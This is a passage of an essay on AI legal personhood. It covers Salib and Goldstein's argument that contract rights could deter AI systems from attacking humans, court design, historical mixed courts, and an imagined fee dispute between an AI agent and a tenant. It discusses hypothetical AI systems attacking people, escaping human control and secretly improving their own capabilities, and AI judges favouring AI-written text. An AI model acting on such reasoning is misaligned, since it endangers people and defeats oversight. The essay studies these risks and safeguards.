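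A powerful AI also has to want something that people can supply. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they explain with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would have a reason to stop supporting them. The argument therefore depends partly on which resource runs out first.

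Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but AI systems might be able to copy themselves or permanently disable everyone on the other side, which none of these traders could do.

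### Courts that both sides expect to be fair

A contract changes behaviour only if breaking it leaves a party worse off. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5 in the model, and the seller gets nothing. With courts, the seller sues, a neutral judge orders payment, and each side ends up with 2 after legal costs. The buyer gets 3 if he pays on time, so he pays.

Salib and Goldstein assume that the court always gets this right. Their payoffs also make it possible to work out how often it has to. Let *q* be the probability that an unpaid AI seller sues and wins. A buyer who refuses to pay can then expect:

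2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*

This is less than 3 only if *q* is above two-thirds. If AI sellers won only half of their sound claims, a buyer would get 3.5 on average by not paying, and AI sellers would soon have little reason to deliver. A court biased towards AI sellers would also discourage trade, because people would stop paying in advance for work they might never receive.

Both sides must also believe the court is fair. In the full model, peaceful trade and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, so each side will trade only if it expects the other to do the same. If an AI system wrongly thought a fair court was biased, it would have little reason to rely on contracts.

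Courts can't enforce the most important promise, not to attack at all, because if an AI system broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small deals that ordinary courts can enforce. They include due process among the rights an AI would need in such cases, but leave open how courts should adapt to nonhuman parties.

Courts would also have to enforce the duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to an AI's rights, because an AI that earns money could use it to become strong enough to attack humans with little risk to itself. These duties might include reporting how it uses its computing power and getting human approval before improving its own capabilities. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty for a breach on how far it helped the AI escape control, since the breach may not yet have harmed anyone. Judges would need considerable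 technical knowledge to estimate that.

### Company, person or property

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that people discussing AI often confuse two separate kinds of legal personhood. A company is a legal person because the law created it, and the law can dissolve it, whereas the law recognises a human being as a person because of what she is. Even when a country gives rights to a river, they write, the legal person is an organisation of people with duties towards the river, not the river itself.

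Salib and Goldstein use the company as their model, but people own companies and can take the profits. If people owned an AI in the same way, they could take its earnings, and it would again have little to lose by attacking. The AI would therefore have to keep what it earns, which would make it a company that nobody owns. A legislature could also abolish rights it had created for convenience, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to trade. Rights based on the AI's nature would be harder to withdraw, but someone would first have to establish what that nature is, which is the question Salib and Goldstein try to avoid.

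Alexander and colleagues find that the law treats AI as an object everywhere it has ruled on the matter. They think this may work for today's disputes over copyright and liability, but they expect more trouble when people want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, since no one can legally marry an object or leave it an inheritance.

In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, describes personhood as a flexible and political concept that has changed throughout American history. She expects that judges will have to weigh competing claims about harm, agency and responsibility. Judges have much less room to do so in states that ban AI personhood, such as Idaho and Utah.

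In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) thinks that most states could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He worries mainly that people would use AI persons to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could argue that the car should pay for the injuries it caused, but a victim could not collect from a car that owned nothing. He cites Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, whose 2017 article on "synthetic persons" argues against AI personhood largely because such persons would be hard to hold to account.

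People who would keep AI an object for this reason can still let it do business. Software already makes trades and contracts for its users, and the law treats its mistakes as the users' own. One of Chesterman's options would let AI act for people but never in its own name, so a human or a company would always be liable.

That seems the better rule for the AI systems people can still control. It gives a victim someone to sue, and it has little downside if the AI could not win a fight anyway. But it doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because an AI that can't own anything has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before any AI is dangerous, as a signal of good faith. A legislature that agreed could reduce the accountability problem by requiring each AI party to carry insurance and by keeping its maker liable for anything the insurance did not cover.

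Chesterman also describes the failed lawsuits for two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The courts reasoned that rights come with duties, which chimpanzees can't bear. Critics replied that babies can't bear duties either but are still persons. An AI that could own money would pass this test more easily than a chimpanzee, because a judge could fine it. That suggests the test has little to do with whether a party can suffer.

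Most people seem to oppose giving AI a right to sue, even if it can suffer. For *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed about a thousand American adults and told them to assume that the AI could feel pleasure and pain. Only about a third would let it sue or count as a legal person in at least some cases, the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included companies, animals and people not yet born. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have moved in either direction, but the result still gives an AI party reason to worry about a human jury.

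### Half-foreign juries and mixed courts

An English statute of 1354 addressed a similar worry by letting a foreigner in a dispute with an English person have a jury of six English and six foreign members, if enough foreigners lived in the area. The foreign jurors did not have to come from the foreigner's country. Juries normally had to agree unanimously, so neither half could outvote the other. Parliament abolished these juries in 1870.

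Egypt's Mixed Courts, which sat from 1876 to 1949, instead had foreign judges. Before 1876, an Egyptian who wanted to sue a French merchant usually had to do so in the French consul's court. The new courts heard civil and commercial disputes between Egyptians and foreigners, and between foreigners of different nationalities, under codes modelled on French law. Originally, three foreign judges and two Egyptian judges decided a case at first instance, and foreigners also had a majority on appeal.

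Both institutions gave outsiders some judges who were also outsiders, but they settled disagreements differently. The jury had to be unanimous, which protected both sides but meant it could fail to reach a verdict. Majority rule in Egypt allowed every case to be decided, but one side had to hold the majority. Foreigners held it because European governments had the power to insist on it, not because it was fairest to Egyptians. If AI companies became powerful enough to demand seats for their models, those seats might likewise reflect bargaining strength more than fairness.

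The comparison with AI fails because six copies of one model, unlike six foreign jurors, may amount to a single juror with six votes. The copies can give different answers because an LLM's output is partly random, but that randomness adds no independent judgment. Using six different models would help only partly, since different models can make the same mistake, as Demir's did.

The other difference is that an AI party might run on the same model as the judge. A Venetian juror might sympathise with a Venetian merchant, but they were still two different people. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best seen as one decision-maker. On that view, an AI judge could come close to deciding its own case. A copy instructed to judge may have a different goal from a copy instructed to collect a debt, but the person on the other side cannot easily check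 this. The AI party could also test its arguments on its own copy of the judge thousands of times before filing them.

### An AI agent claims $180

The rest of this section is an analysis of an imaginary case, and the evidence it uses comes from disputes between people and companies.

Suppose a legislature has adopted the proposal. A tenant whose landlord kept $900 of her deposit hires an AI agent to get it back, for 20% of any money "recovered through its efforts". The agent sends the landlord three letters. The tenant then phones him and loses her temper, and he repays the $900 the next day. The agent claims its $180, but the tenant refuses to pay because she thinks her phone call persuaded him. The agent files a 40,000-word log of its work, while she has only her memory of the call.

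Four kinds of tribunal could hear the claim:

| Tribunal | Impartiality | Ability to understand both parties | Accountability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | No tie to the agent's developer, but may sympathise with the tenant | Good on the phone call, weak on the log | One named person answers for the ruling | To other human judges |
| AI judge | Poor if it shares the agent's model, uncertain if it does not | Can process the whole log, but may miss what the tenant fails to explain | Nobody made the decision, so the court answers only for choosing the system | A copy would probably repeat the error, so a human must hear it |
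| Panel of two people and one AI system | Mixed, but the people can always outvote the AI | Potentially the best | Three members share it | A written dissent shows the appeal court where they disagreed |
| Human judge with an AI assistant from an unrelated developer | No obvious tie, though the assistant may still favour AI-written text | Good, if the judge checks what the assistant reports | The judge answers for the ruling | To other human judges, with the assistant's output on file |

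Sympathy could be a serious problem for human judges. It swayed federal judges in the war-crimes experiment, and a tenant who has fought for her $900 is much more sympathetic than a piece of software. A court could measure this by giving judges files that are identical except that the claimant is either an AI agent or a self-employed debt collector. If the debt collector won 75% of the time and the agent 50%, the judges would be treating them differently for no legal reason. If all the claims were sound, the agent's rate would also be below the two-thirds needed for contracts to work in the model.

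An AI judge avoids this sympathy but may lean the other way, because self-preference could make it favour the agent's papers over the tenant's. It would probably do better on a clear rule, such as a deadline for payment, since GPT-5 made no errors in the choice-of-law experiment. Whether the landlord paid because of three letters or one phone call depends on his motives, so the judge might have to ask him.

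A human judge working alone, reading 250 words a minute, would need two hours and forty minutes to read the log, which makes little sense for $180. An AI assistant could find the entries from the day before the landlord paid. The judge could then read those herself and decide whether the letters probably led him to pay. As with a draft judgment, she should write down her provisional view before she sees the assistant's recommendation.

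If an AI judge makes a mistake, the tenant also has nobody to hold responsible. Chesterman worries that makers will use AI persons to avoid responsibility, and a court could use an AI judge similarly. The problem is milder with a panel, but if the AI member drafts the ruling and the two people sign it, each may assume that the other has checked it.

Appeals would favour the agent. If it has 5,000 clients on the same contract, each with about $180 at stake, a ruling on what "through its efforts" means could be worth up to $900,000 to the agent but only $180 to the tenant. The agent can also draft an appeal in seconds. The landlord with 4,000 flats has a similar advantage over the tenant, but he has to pay a lawyer for each filing.

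Courts could limit this advantage by treating all copies of the agent as one party. If one copy lost on the meaning of the clause, another could not argue the point again before a different judge. Other tenants should still be free to argue it, because they took no part in the first case. The agent could also pay the tenant's costs whenever it wanted to use her case as a test.

For a $180 claim, the best choice is the human judge with an unrelated assistant, because it puts one person in charge and costs much less than a panel. A panel would make more sense for an appeal affecting 5,000 contracts, where a mistake would be expensive and a written dissent would be useful. An AI judge might be acceptable for a bill that nobody disputes, provided the client can easily ask for a human.

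This choice leaves humans with the final decision in every contested case, so an AI party might reasonably expect to lose more often than it should. The court could publish how often AI parties win against people and repeat the identical-files test every year. Both sides would then have some evidence about whether to trust the court.

### What the human in charge would need to know

Courts already have ways to decide cases on subjects the judge does not know well. English judges in shipping cases have long sat with experienced mariners, called assessors, who advise them on seamanship but have no vote. An AI assistant could have a similar role, but a judge would also need help from a person who understands AI and works for neither developer.

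In the tenant's case, the judge or that adviser would have to be able to:

- tell whether the agent wrote its log at the time or produced it later for the lawsuit
- read the agent's instructions, and see whether its operator changed them after the dispute began
- find out whether the agent and the assistant come from the same underlying model, which different brand names can hide
- run the assistant several times on reworded questions and recognise an unstable answer
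- investigate conflicts of interest among the developers, including investments in each other

The judge would need legal power to demand these records. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI, partly because secrecy would make it harder for people to estimate what an AI can do. A court has a similar reason to want access, but it should not publish everything it sees. The log might contain other clients' private details, and a rival could copy the agent's instructions.

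She would also need ordinary knowledge of how people deal with landlords. An expert on language models might show that the agent's letters were accurate and well timed without realising that many landlords ignore the first three letters from anyone.

### Whether the AI party has interests

The court could treat the agent and the tenant equally, with the same notice, the same time to speak and the same right of appeal, without learning whether the agent cares about the result. It does not need to know this to decide who owes $180. Companies recover debts every day even though a company feels nothing when a customer fails to pay.

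Salib and Goldstein see this as an advantage of their approach, because judges can observe how an AI behaves, but people don't agree on how to detect consciousness. They add that contract and property rights might serve an AI's welfare better than rights designed to protect it, since the AI could choose for itself what to pursue. This is plausible if the AI has welfare. If it has none, the rights could still prevent conflict, but the $180 would not benefit the agent in the way that $900 benefits the tenant.

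The question is harder to avoid in other kinds of case. Salib and Goldstein ask whether an AI could claim damages for emotional distress, and what that would mean if it had no emotions, but leave the matter open. Penalties raise the same problem. Suppose the agent secretly improves its own capabilities and the court considers deleting it. If the agent has no interests, deletion is closer to revoking a company's licence than to an execution. If it does have interests, deletion might be the most severe sentence the court can give. Even if the hearing treated both parties perfectly equally, the judge would not learn from it which of these she was ordering.
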